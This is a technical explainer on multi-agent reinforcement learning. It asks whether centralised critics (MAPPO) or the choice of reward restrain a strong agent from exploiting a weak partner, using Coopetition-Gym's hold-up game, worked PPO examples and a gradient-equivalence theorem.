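# Exploitation under unequal power in multi-agent reinforcement learning: independent learners and centralised critics

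## Two agents with unequal power and two ways to train them

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent observes some of its surroundings, acts, and receives a numerical reward. Over many repetitions, its learning rule shifts its behaviour towards actions that bring more reward. Much of the field concerns teams with a single goal, such as units in a computer game that win or lose together. Other problems are more like the relationship between a manufacturer and its supplier. Both profit from working together, but they compete over the proceeds, and the manufacturer may be far better placed to dictate terms.

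If a designer trains two such agents side by side, the better-placed one (the strong agent) may learn to profit at the expense of the other (the weak agent). One explanation is the training method. According to the documentation of Coopetition-Gym's *PartnerHoldUp-v0*, which simulates a relationship between a strong partner and a weak one that cannot easily leave, agents that learn separately amplify the imbalance, while a training aid with information about both agents tempers it. Other explanations are the reward each agent receives, the rules of the game, and the agents' failure to account for each other's learning. All of these explanations rely on the same few concepts, and much of the dispute depends on how clearly those concepts are distinguished.

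### The game

The formal setting is a Markov game. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, build it from a set of states and, for each agent, a set of actions, a set of observations and a reward function. With a strong agent $S$ and a weak agent $W$, one step runs as follows. The game is in state $s$. Each agent $i$ receives an observation $o_i$, which may reveal all of $s$ or only part of it, and picks an action $a_i$ with probability $\pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)$; the function $\pi_i$ is the agent's policy. The rules then draw the next state from a distribution that depends only on $s$ and the two actions (hence "Markov") and pay each agent its own reward $r_i(s, a_S, a_W)$. Each agent learns to maximise its own expected return,

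$$J_i = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_i^t\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

Each agent $i$ has its own reward function $r_i$, so one agent can gain from another's loss. This cannot happen in the standard model of a team, where all agents share one reward function. Game theorists call games with separate rewards general-sum when the players' interests neither coincide nor cancel out.

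This example is invented and used throughout. At each step, the strong agent can either *share*, which gives each agent a reward of 4, or *squeeze*, which gives the strong agent 6 and the weak agent 1.

### How an agent learns from its reward

A policy-gradient method adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of a policy, in practice the weights of a neural network, in the direction that raises the expected return. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the usual estimate of that direction:

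$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, \hat A_t\big].$$

The average runs over a batch of recorded steps. The first factor points towards parameters that make the recorded action more likely. The second, the advantage $\hat A_t$, measures how much better the action turned out than expected and sets the sign and size of the update.

"Than expected" requires a forecast, and the forecast comes from the critic, a second learned function $V(s)$ that estimates future return. The simplest advantage estimate compares the forecast before the action with what followed:

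$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

Most implementations add up these differences over several steps with shrinking weights, $\hat A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$, where $\lambda$ controls how quickly the weights shrink. Training reduces the squared gap between the critic's forecasts and the returns the agent went on to collect. An agent could learn from raw returns without a critic, but they are noisy. Lowe and colleagues point out that they are even noisier with several agents, because an agent's reward depends on what the others happened to do.

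Suppose, for example, that the strong agent's policy has one parameter, $\theta$, and that the agent squeezes with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, which is 0.5 at $\theta = 0$. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, and let the critic's value for the next state be 10 whatever the strong agent does. The current state is worth the average reward of 5 plus 0.9 times 10, or 14. The strong agent squeezes and receives 6, so the advantage is $6 + 9 - 14 = 1$. The gradient of the log-probability at $\theta = 0$ is 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.3, $\theta$ rises by 0.15 and the probability of squeezing rises from 0.50 to about 0.54.

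The weak agent's loss of 3 points is not part of this calculation and can affect it only by changing what happens next. Suppose the weak agent responds to a squeeze by withholding effort, so that the following state is worth 7 to the strong agent instead of 10. Squeezing then brings $6 + 6.3 = 12.3$, against an average over both actions of 12.65. The advantage is $-0.35$, so the same rule makes squeezing less frequent.

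Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adds a limit on how far one batch of experience can move the policy. Write $\rho_t(\theta)$ for the probability of the recorded action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO maximises

$$L(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t(\theta)\hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t(\theta), 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\big],$$

with $\epsilon$ typically 0.2. In the first version of the example, where the advantage is 1, repeated steps on the same sample take the probability of squeezing from 0.50 to 0.54, 0.57 and 0.61. At that point the ratio is 1.22, above the ceiling of 1.2. The objective is flat there, and the sample gives no further push. (The last step overshoots slightly; the clip removes the incentive to go further but does not fence the policy in.)

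Clipping matters a lot for stability. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and $-0.39$ with no limit. PPO is still in use, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the same clipped objective. Clipping is neutral with regard to exploitation, though, because it limits the size of a step whichever agent the step favours.

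### IPPO and MAPPO

The simplest way to train two agents is to run this procedure separately for each one. An independent learner uses its own observations and rewards and treats the other agent as part of the environment. This makes learning difficult because the environment keeps changing as the other agent learns.

The usual response is centralised training with decentralised execution. In *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) describe agents that train offline with access to information about the whole system, then act on local information alone. Methods with a critic suit this scheme because they use the critic only during training. The critic can therefore draw on information that the agents will lack during execution, and the designer can discard the critic after training.

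The PPO versions of the two approaches are IPPO (independent PPO) and MAPPO (multi-agent PPO). In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) distinguish them only by the critic's input.

| | IPPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the policy | the agent's own observation | the agent's own observation |
| Input to the critic | the agent's own observation | all agents' observations or the full state, sometimes also the other agents' actions |
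| Reward the critic predicts | whichever reward the designer assigns | whichever reward the designer assigns |
| One network for several agents | optional | optional |
| What remains after training | the policy | the policy |

Implementations of MAPPO differ in what the centralised critic takes in. The critic of Yu and colleagues takes in global information about the state. The version described in *Proximal Policy Optimization Family*, part of the documentation for the MARLlib software library, also takes in the other agents' actions. The difference between MAPPO and IPPO can also disappear, as Yu and colleagues found in a football simulation where every player's observation already contained the full state. They reported one set of results for both methods under one name.

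Both methods come from research on teams, and Yu and colleagues state that their IPPO and MAPPO assume a common reward, but the formulas do not require one. *EU-ETS under attack?* (Gonzalez-Ruiz, Rodriguez-Pardo and colleagues, 2026) uses IPPO to model profit-maximising generating companies in a stylised Italian electricity market. *MAPPO-LCR* (2025) applies MAPPO to a public-goods game on a grid, in which each player decides whether to contribute to a common pot. The critic receives the state of the whole grid as input, while each policy receives only its local state.

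Three older methods, MADDPG, COMA and QMIX, often come up in the same debate. MADDPG, which Lowe and colleagues introduced, gives each agent its own centralised critic, fitted to that agent's reward, so that it can handle agents with conflicting goals. COMA trains one centralised critic for a whole team and compares each action with an estimate of the reward the team would have received had that agent acted differently. QMIX combines the agents' separate action values into a team value through a network built so that a rise in one agent's value never lowers the team's. MADDPG has fallen out of wide use because newer methods such as MAPPO often perform better, according to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), but many newer methods keep its centralised critic.

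### Three choices under one word

"Centralised" can refer to what information the critic receives, whose reward it predicts, or whether the agents share networks. A designer can make each of these choices separately, and published methods combine them in different ways.

Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) established IPPO in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*. They gave each agent a critic that took in only local observations, but they fitted every critic to the team's reward, and all the agents shared one critic network and one policy network. These agents were independent learners by only one of the three standards, that of information. Pant and Yu (2026) define the term more strictly in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, the technical report on the benchmark suite that contains the hold-up game. Their independent learner has its own policy and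 its own critic, and trains only on its own observations and rewards. They sort the suite's 16 training algorithms into seven independent learners and nine with centralised training.

Conversely, a critic can take in every agent's observations and still predict each agent's own return. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) train two agents with MAPPO and a critic that receives both agents' observations. The critic has a separate output for each agent, trained on that agent's own return. With a strong and a weak agent, such a critic would learn in detail how squeezing the weak agent affects the strong agent's future rewards. Whether the strong agent then squeezes less depends on whether squeezing increases its own return.

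Sharing networks is difficult when the agents are unequal. Yu and colleagues share parameters only among agents with identical observation and action spaces, and they used separate networks in the one task where the agents differed. A strong and a weak agent usually differ in these spaces. If they share a policy, its input has to indicate the agent's role. If they share a critic that has a single output and no role input, training will pull its prediction towards a blend of two very different returns.

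In *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) see this kind of bundling across the whole field. They argue that papers tend to present complete algorithms, which makes it hard to tell which component produced a result. They propose eight separate modules, including the reward model, the learning rule and the mode of training. The same problem affects the study of exploitation. If one experiment pairs local critics with private rewards and another pairs a centralised critic with a team reward, either change could explain a difference in how the weak agent fares. Separating the two matters because Lyu and colleagues prove for teams that, with the reward held fixed, local and centralised critics based on the agents' histories have the same expected gradient.

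### Private, integrated and team reward

Pant and Yu separate the payoff $\pi_i$ that the game produces for agent $i$ from the reward $R_i$ on which the agent trains. (The symbol $\pi_i$ here means a payoff and not a policy.) The same payoffs can then feed three kinds of reward:

$$R_i^{\text{private}} = \pi_i, \qquad R_i^{\text{integrated}} = \pi_i + \sum_{j \neq i} D_{ij}\,\pi_j, \qquad R_i^{\text{team}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \pi_j.$$

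Private reward is the agent's own payoff. Team reward, which Pant and Yu call cooperative, is the average payoff of the $n$ agents. Integrated reward lies between the two. The dependence weight $D_{ij}$, from 0 to 1, sets how much of agent $j$'s payoff enters agent $i$'s reward. In some of Pant and Yu's environments, the integrated reward also includes a term for trust, loyalty or reciprocity.

The choice of reward can reverse what the strong agent learns. On private reward, squeezing beats sharing by 6 to 4. On integrated reward with $D_{SW} = 0.35$, the strong agent's weight in the hold-up game, squeezing still beats sharing by 6.35 to 5.4, and sharing wins only if the weight exceeds two thirds. On team reward, sharing wins by 4 to 3.5. These results hold whatever the critic takes as input.

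Pant and Yu use $D_{ij}$ to represent how much one party's outcomes depend on the other's, not how kind one is to the other. In their model of Samsung and Sony's joint venture to make LCD panels, Sony's weight on Samsung's payoff is 0.86 and Samsung's weight on Sony's is 0.64, because Sony relied more on Samsung's factories than the reverse.

On this reading, the more the weak agent depends on the strong one, the more of the strong agent's payoff goes into the weak agent's own reward. In the hold-up game, where the weak agent's weight is $D_{WS} = 0.85$, its integrated reward is 7.4 when the strong agent shares and 6.1 when it squeezes, so a payoff loss of 3 becomes a reward loss of 1.3. The weak agent therefore has less reason to learn to resist. Anyone who judges its situation by its training reward will also underestimate the harm, so it is safer to compare payoffs.

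### Where the power comes from

Structural power is an advantage built into the game, so one agent has it before either has learned anything. It takes several forms, but excludes any advantage an agent gains by learning to play better.

A larger *endowment* gives an agent more to commit or withhold at each step. In the hold-up game, the strong agent has 120 units and the weak agent has 80. A larger *bargaining share* entitles an agent to more of what the two produce together, and in the same game the strong agent gets 60 per cent and the weak agent 40. *Lower dependence* means an agent's fortunes are less tied to its partner's. Better *outside options* raise what an agent would earn if the relationship ended, which makes it easier to leave. The *power to punish or exclude* lets an agent harm its partner directly, as a platform does when it removes a software developer from its store. Pant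 and Yu's suite also includes games with this last feature, such as a public-goods game with punishment and a shared-resource game with escalating sanctions.

These advantages affect different parts of the model. Endowment limits the available actions, and bargaining share changes the payoffs. In Pant and Yu's formulation, dependence changes the integrated reward, but this effect disappears when agents train on private reward. In the hold-up game, dependence also magnifies every change in an agent's trust, which is a running score of how well its partner has behaved. That effect remains whichever reward the agents train on. Outside options matter only if an agent can leave. The advantages need not all favour the same agent. An agent with a small endowment and an easy exit may be in a better position than one with a large endowment and no alternative partner. The hold-up game gives the weak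 agent a similar offsetting advantage, since the relationship ends if its trust in the strong agent falls too low.

### What counts as exploitation

Exploitation here means that the strong agent gains by pushing the weak agent's return below a stated fair benchmark. Both the strong agent's gain and the weak agent's shortfall are required. The definition concerns returns, not intentions. The benchmark is the outcome of sharing, which gives each agent 4.

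- A squeeze, with 6 for the strong agent and 1 for the weak, is exploitation.
- An outcome of 8 and 5 is more unequal than the benchmark in absolute terms, but the weak agent is better off than under it. That is inequality without exploitation.
- At 3 and 2 both agents have fallen short. Here they have failed to coordinate, and a method that lifts them back to 4 and 4 has improved coordination without having restrained anybody.

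The last case is easy to misread in experimental results. If a new training method raises the weak agent's return, readers also need the strong agent's return to tell which problem the method solved.

Pant and Yu use a related test in their audit of the suite. They set all agents to the same level of cooperation (20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of endowment), halve one agent's contribution, and label the result exploitative if that agent gains and the others lose. Because the test uses fixed actions, its result does not depend on the training algorithm. It shows whether an agent has an incentive to exploit the others in a given game, but not whether a trained agent would do so.

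Several measures of exploitation apply to trained agents, and they can disagree. The simplest is the weak agent's share of the total payoff, which is one seventh after a squeeze. It needs no benchmark, but without one it cannot separate exploitation from ordinary inequality. The weak agent's shortfall from the fair benchmark, 3 points in the example, follows the definition most closely. However, somebody has to choose the benchmark, and an equal split, a split in proportion to contributions and the result of a formal bargaining model can all give different answers. A third measure compares the weak agent's return with its outside option. If it could earn 2 elsewhere, a payoff of 1 leaves it worse off than if it had left. If it could earn only 0.5, the relationship passes this test even though the shortfall is still 3, so the measure is most lenient when the weak agent's outside option is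 worst. For the hold-up game, Coopetition-Gym reports an "exploitation rate" that compares actions rather than payoffs, subtracting the fraction of its endowment that the weak agent contributes from the fraction that the strong agent contributes of its own.

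## The case that independent learners exploit and a centralised critic restrains them

The first explanation for exploitation is the training method. On this view, a strong agent that trains as an independent learner soon learns that exploiting its partner increases its own reward, but learns much later, if ever, how this affects the relationship. A centralised critic helps it learn about that effect earlier. This explanation is compatible with the game itself encouraging exploitation. Coopetition-Gym's *Environment Reference*, for example, attributes the risk of exploitation in the hold-up game to the power asymmetry built into it. But the explanation also holds that, under the same rules and rewards, independent learning widens the gap between the agents while a centralised critic narrows it.

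If this view is right, a centralised critic would help designers who can't change an agent's environment or reward. The designer of a purchasing agent usually cannot change the market in which the agent will buy, and the company paying for the agent may refuse to train it on its suppliers' profits. A centralised critic requires neither, and the trained agent runs without the critic. The evidence for this view comes mainly from one game, PartnerHoldUp-v0, and one table of results.

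### The hold-up game

The game takes its name from a problem in economics. A supplier invests in something that is useful to only one buyer, such as dedicated tooling. The buyer can then demand better terms, because the supplier cannot use the investment to serve anyone else. Pant and Yu cite car and electronics manufacturers and their specialised suppliers as real examples.

In Coopetition-Gym's version, a strong agent and a weak agent interact for up to 100 steps. At each step, both agents decide how much of their own endowment to contribute to the partnership.

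| | Strong agent | Weak agent |
|---|---|---|
| Endowment per step | 120 | 80 |
| Baseline contribution | 42 | 28 |
| Bargaining share | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Dependence weight on the partner's payoff | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| Initial trust in the partner | 0.55 | 0.55 |

With contributions $a_S$ and $a_W$, the payoffs are

$$\pi_S = (120 - a_S) + 20\ln(1 + a_S) + 0.60\,G,$$
$$\pi_W = (80 - a_W) + 20\ln(1 + a_W) + 0.40\,G.$$

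The first term is what the agent keeps. The second is what it gains directly from its own contribution, with diminishing returns. The third is its share of the joint value $G$. In Pant and Yu's general model, joint value is proportional to the geometric mean of the contributions. This game sets the constant of proportionality to 0.60, so $G = 0.60\sqrt{a_S a_W}$, which is zero if either agent contributes nothing. The agents train on integrated reward, with the dependence weights shown above.

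Suppose the strong agent contributes 60 and the weak agent 40, half of their endowments, and the strong agent then cuts its contribution to 30. It keeps 30 more units but loses 13.5 from its own production and 5.2 from its share of the joint value. Its payoff rises by 11.3 and the weak agent's falls by 3.4. Even with 35 per cent of the weak agent's loss subtracted, the strong agent's training reward rises by 10.1.

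Trust is what makes the cut costly later. Each agent has a trust score between 0 and 1 for its partner. The score rises when the partner contributes more than its baseline and falls when the partner contributes less. For the weak agent's trust $T$ in the strong agent, Pant and Yu's general rule and this game's settings give the following changes after a clear signal:

$$\text{rise: } 0.10\,(1 - T)(1 + 0.70 \times 0.85), \qquad \text{fall: } 0.35\,T\,(1 + 0.70 \times 0.85).$$

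A signal is clear if the contribution differs from the baseline by more than a unit or two. From the starting level of 0.55, one step of good treatment raises the weak agent's trust to 0.62, and one step of bad treatment cuts it to 0.24. The same bad treatment would cut the strong agent's trust in the weak agent only to 0.31, because the strong agent's dependence weight is lower. Bad treatment also adds to a reputation-damage score, which fades slowly and limits how far trust can recover. According to the documentation, trust also affects both payoffs directly, but the payoff formulas do not include it.

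The game ends early if the weak agent's trust falls below 0.10, which represents the weak agent leaving. The strong agent's trust cannot end the game. If the strong agent contributes 30, which is 12 units below its baseline, for three steps in a row, the weak agent's trust falls from 0.55 to 0.24, then 0.11, then 0.05. The game then ends with 97 steps unplayed. The strong agent has gained about 34 points but loses everything it would have earned in those remaining steps.

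According to the documentation, the strong agent can either exploit the weak agent until the weak agent's trust nears the threshold, or hold back to preserve the relationship. The dispute about training methods is over which of these strategies an agent learns.

### The reported results

Coopetition-Gym reports results for four untrained policies and two training methods, all shown in the table below. The totals and the weak agent's shares are calculated from the two returns.

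| Policy or method | Strong return | Weak return | Total | Weak agent's share | Final trust | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 78.2 | 45.6 | 123.8 | 36.8% | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Constant (fair) | 95.4 | 62.8 | 158.2 | 39.7% | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Strong exploits | 108.3 | 38.2 | 146.5 | 26.1% | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Weak defensive | 86.5 | 58.4 | 144.9 | 40.3% | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| IPPO | 102.6 | 52.4 | 155.0 | 33.8% | 0.38 | 0.55 |
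| MAPPO | 98.2 | 64.2 | 162.4 | 39.5% | 0.52 | 0.40 |

The strong agent earns 4.4 points less under MAPPO than under IPPO, and the weak agent earns 11.8 points more. This raises their combined total by 7.4 points and the weak agent's share of it from about 34 to about 40 per cent. The pair also finishes with more trust. The documentation describes MAPPO's outcomes as more balanced.

The "fair" constant policy can serve as the benchmark for exploitation, although its contributions are not documented. Under IPPO, the strong agent scores 7.2 points above this benchmark and the weak agent 10.4 points below it, which is exploitation. Under MAPPO, both agents score above it, the strong agent by 2.8 points and the weak agent by 1.4. On these figures, MAPPO eliminates the exploitation and lowers the strong agent's return by about 4 per cent.

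The results for the other untrained policies are consistent with this. A strong agent with a fixed exploitative policy gains 12.9 points over the benchmark, so the IPPO agent has learned to take a little over half as much. A weak agent with a fixed defensive policy gets the largest share in the table, 40.3 per cent, but of a much smaller total. Both agents do better under MAPPO than when the weak agent uses this defensive policy.

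The last two columns need some care. The sample code in Coopetition-Gym's *Evaluation Protocol* records final trust as the pair's average, whereas the exit rule uses only the weak agent's trust. A higher exploitation rate, according to the documentation, means that the strong agent is exploiting its power more. (Whether the formula fits the reported values is a matter for the later check of the benchmark.)

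The statistical support is weak. The protocol specifies five training runs for each algorithm and 100 evaluation episodes, along with 95 per cent confidence intervals, significance tests and effect sizes. The results table has none of these statistics, only single numbers, so readers cannot tell whether a gap of 11.8 points is large compared with the variation between training runs. Extra evaluation episodes would not settle this, because they would only measure the same few trained pairs more precisely.

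The results appear on a documentation page, not in a research paper. Pant and Yu's technical report of May 2026 does not include the table but presents a separate study of 16 training algorithms. In *Benchmark Results*, Pant and Yu (2026) describe comprehensive algorithm comparisons as forthcoming.

The page also has a separate table of expected performance. For independent PPO, it lists "exploitation" for the strong agent and "defensive" for the weak agent, with a note that the power asymmetry grows. For MAPPO, it lists "moderate" for both, with a note that centralisation helps coordination. The reported results closely match these expectations, which would support the view if the expectations came first, but the page does not date either table.

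The third row of the table of expectations covers a hierarchical method, in which the strong agent commits to a contribution and the weak agent responds. This method is expected to let the strong agent extract the most it can, but the page reports no results for it. So the documentation's claim that the weak agent is protected applies only to MAPPO's kind of centralisation, not to every departure from independent learning.

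### An early gain and a late cost

The documentation explains the result only in short notes, but its description of the game supports a fuller argument, which starts with the immediate rewards. When the strong agent halves its contribution from 60 to 30, its training reward rises by 10.1. When the weak agent halves its contribution from 40 to 20, its payoff rises by 3.2 but the strong agent's falls by 5.2. The weak agent's training reward includes 85 per cent of that loss, so it falls by 1.2 overall. If the agents followed only these immediate rewards, the strong agent would learn to withhold and the weak agent would learn to keep giving.

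The signals that could correct this come later. Coopetition-Gym's *TrustDilemma-v0*, which documents a symmetric version of the game, describes the task as resisting short-term gains from defection to keep the trust that yields more in the long run. Pant and Yu likewise recommend the hold-up game for studying long-horizon credit assignment, which means tracing a late consequence back to the action that caused it.

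The delay matters because PPO's advantage estimate gives less weight to later prediction errors. With the *Evaluation Protocol*'s sample settings of $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, an error $k$ steps after an action enters that action's advantage with a weight of about $0.94^k$. The gain from the squeeze counts in full, but a loss the critic failed to foresee counts at 54 per cent of its size if it arrives ten steps later, and at 16 per cent if it arrives thirty steps later.

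Restraint depends heavily on how well the critic predicts the later loss. When the prediction is accurate, the critic's forecast drops as soon as trust drops, so the loss enters the advantage in the same step as the gain. In the earlier numerical example, a fall in the value of the next state from 10 to 7 turned the advantage of squeezing from positive to negative.

On this view, an independent learner's critic predicts returns badly because it treats the partner as part of the environment. Early in training, the weak agent has not yet learned to protect itself, so the strong agent collects many examples in which exploiting it barely reduces the strong agent's own returns. Later the weak agent contributes less. The strong agent's critic then lowers its estimates of returns in general, without linking the fall to the exploitation that caused it.

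The decline can then reinforce itself. Joint value depends on both contributions, so the strong agent has less reason to contribute when the weak agent becomes more cautious. If the strong agent contributes 60 and the weak agent drops from 50 to its baseline of 28, the joint value the strong agent gets from contributing one more unit falls by a quarter. This gives the strong agent a reason to withhold even more, which in turn makes the weak agent more cautious. The IPPO row is consistent with this account. Compared with the fair constant policy, the strong agent earns more, the weak agent earns less, the total is lower, and final trust is lower.

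### What a joint view adds

A centralised critic takes both agents' observations as input, so it can learn that a strong agent with a high current payoff and a distrustful partner is in a worse position than one with a slightly lower payoff and a willing partner. The strong agent still pursues its own return, but it has a better forecast of how much return it will lose by mistreating its partner. If the forecast is accurate enough, the strong agent learns that it earns more by exploiting less, and the weak agent no longer needs to defend itself. This would explain why MAPPO's total is both higher and more evenly divided than IPPO's.

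The overview page of Coopetition-Gym's documentation offers some wider support, from 760 experiments with 20 algorithms in ten of the suite's games. A fixed policy of contributing half the endowment outperformed every learning algorithm, and returns rose with trust (correlation 0.55). The documentation's interpretation is that predictable cooperation builds trust and that trust drives performance. This fits the idea that learning agents damage valuable relationships for small gains, though larger contributions could also raise trust and returns separately. The page also reports that methods with centralised training performed similarly, and its conclusion is that the centralised critic matters more than the design of the policy. The similarity suggests that these methods share something important, but does not show that they treat weak partners better.

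Two details of the hold-up game make the argument harder to apply there. First, both agents already observe the full state, including the previous contributions, all trust scores and the dependence weights, so a local critic could in principle detect falling trust as readily as a centralised one. Second, the documentation does not specify whether the MAPPO critic predicted each agent's own return or a shared return. If it predicted a shared return, the critic would have changed the agents' goal as well as their information.

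In Pant and Yu's interpretation, centralised training helps when the difficulty is coordinating on a shared outcome and the agents' relationship is stable. Independent learning has the advantage when the agents' own actions keep changing the level of trust or loyalty, because the target of the centralised forecast then keeps changing too. They class the hold-up game as stable, with a strategic structure that stays fixed throughout an episode. In the documented version, however, trust changes from step to step and can end the relationship, so the same reasoning could favour independent learners in the game that is supposed to show their weakness.

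## The case that a centralised critic does not change what an agent is rewarded for

A centralised critic can improve the strong agent's forecast of its own return, but it does not add the weak agent's return to that forecast or give the strong agent's policy new information to act on. The rival explanation therefore attributes exploitation to the reward. Its main support is a theorem in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021). The theorem shows that accurate local and centralised critics change each team member's policy in the same direction on average. Lyu and colleagues later extended the proof in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The agents in these papers share one reward, but the central step of the proof also works for agents with separate rewards.

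### A game with two choices each

Unlike in the earlier example, the weak agent also has a choice. It can invest in the relationship or withhold, and the strong agent can share or take. Taking from a weak agent that invests gives the same payoffs as the earlier squeeze. Each cell lists the strong agent's payoff first.

| | Weak agent invests | Weak agent withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent shares | 4, 4 | 2, 2 |
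| Strong agent takes | 6, 1 | 2.5, 2 |

Suppose the weak agent invests 80 per cent of the time. A local critic does not receive the weak agent's choice as input, so it learns one average payoff for each of the strong agent's actions. The average is $0.8 \times 6 + 0.2 \times 2.5 = 5.3$ for taking and $0.8 \times 4 + 0.2 \times 2 = 3.6$ for sharing, so taking is better by 1.7.

A centralised critic that sees both actions learns all four payoffs separately. It scores a take at 6 when the partner invests and at 2.5 when the partner withholds. But the strong agent must act without observing the partner's choice, so its policy has the same probability of taking in both cases. Over many recorded steps, 80 per cent of the takes score 6 and 20 per cent score 2.5, so the average is again 5.3.

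The updates match as well. Take the one-parameter policy from the first numerical example, at the point where the strong agent takes half the time. The gradient of the log-probability is 0.5 for taking and $-0.5$ for sharing. With the local critic, the expected gradient is

$$0.5(0.5)(5.3) - 0.5(0.5)(3.6) = 0.425.$$

With the centralised critic, it is a sum over the four cells:

$$0.4(0.5)(6) + 0.1(0.5)(2.5) - 0.4(0.5)(4) - 0.1(0.5)(2) = 0.425.$$

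Taking lowers the weak agent's average payoff by 2.4, from 3.6 to 1.2. Changing the strong agent's reward can make it include some of that loss, whereas adding a centralised critic cannot.

| Strong agent's reward | Gain from taking, local critic | Gain from taking, centralised critic |
|---|---|---|
| Private | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| Integrated, with a dependence weight of 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Team | −0.35 | −0.35 |

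The choice of critic makes no difference to what the strong agent learns in any row of the table. It learns to take under private reward and to share under team reward. With an integrated reward, it switches between the two at a dependence weight of about 0.71.

### Why the averages agree

The same reasoning covers games of any length. Let $h_i$ be agent $i$'s history, the sequence of its own observations and actions so far, and let $\mathbf{h}$ and $\mathbf{a}$ be the histories and current actions of both agents. An exact centralised critic gives $Q_i(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$, agent $i$'s expected future return given all of this. Apart from a constant factor, the policy gradient is

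$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J_i = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}}\big[Q_i(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\big].$$

The policy depends only on the agent's own history. The second factor is therefore identical in every case where agent $i$ had history $h_i$ and chose $a_i$, whatever the partner had seen or done. Grouping those cases together and averaging within each group first gives

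$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J_i = \mathbb{E}_{h_i,a_i}\Big[\mathbb{E}\big[Q_i(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) \mid h_i,a_i\big]\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\Big].$$

The inner average is agent $i$'s expected return given only what it saw and did. An exact local critic learns this value, because its training data contain the partner's behaviour in the same proportions. The local critic averages over the partner's behaviour while it learns its values, whereas with a centralised critic the averaging happens later, in the policy update.

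Lyu and colleagues show that a local critic trained by bootstrapping can settle only on the average of the joint values. Bootstrapping, the usual way to train a critic, fits each estimate to the next reward plus the critic's own discounted estimate of what follows. They prove that the averaged joint value satisfies the local critic's Bellman equation, which requires each estimate to agree with the next reward and the next estimate, and that this equation has only one solution when the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. Each round of the update multiplies the largest gap between any two candidate solutions by at most $\gamma$, so two different functions cannot both be solutions.

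The theorem requires critics that are exact for the current policies, which in practice means retraining them fully after every small policy change. Lyu and colleagues call this assumption standard but unrealistic. The theorem also requires each agent to act on its own history alone and the centralised critic to take in the agents' histories. The 2021 proof also cut histories to a fixed length and assumed that their frequencies had settled into a stable distribution. The later version drops both restrictions by weighting each history by its discounted frequency.

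The theorem compares one update from each method, starting from the same policies. The two updates agree at every pair of policies, so with exact critics and very small steps, both methods would follow the same path from the same starting point and reach the same amount of exploitation.

### From a team's reward to private rewards

In the original proof, every critic predicts the team's return, but the grouping step does not depend on this. If the strong agent has reward $r_S$, then $Q_S$ is the expected sum of future $r_S$, and the inner average runs over the weak agent's histories and actions. The weak agent's payoff appears in neither. The argument that the Bellman equation has one solution also works for any bounded reward. The result therefore holds for each agent separately, with its own reward.

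Published work on games with separate rewards uses the same gradient. In *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Fan and Farina (2026) study games such as poker, in which one player's gain is another's loss. They write player $i$'s gradient with a critic that sees the whole state of the game and predicts player $i$'s own return. In the power-market model of Gonzalez-Ruiz and colleagues, the MAPPO critic has one shared body that reads all the companies' observations and a separate output for each company's value. This gives each company's critic more information but does not add rivals' profits to the company's reward.

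PPO-style methods use a state-value critic and a sampled reward, and their update makes the point more directly. Xiao, Tan and Amato (2022), in *Asynchronous Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, set out the local and centralised forms side by side for a team. With a private reward substituted for the shared one, the advantages are

$$\text{local: } r_i + \gamma V_i(h_i') - V_i(h_i), \qquad \text{centralised: } r_i + \gamma V_i(x') - V_i(x),$$

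where $x$ is whatever central information the critic receives and a prime marks the next step. The reward $r_i$ is the same in both.

The convergence result for teams does not carry over to agents with separate rewards. In a team, agents that follow the exact gradient move towards a local optimum that is also a Nash equilibrium, a point where no agent gains by changing its policy alone. When two agents each follow the gradient of their own return, they can cycle indefinitely or settle on policies that are bad for both. The equality means only that both kinds of critic push the agents' policies in the same direction.

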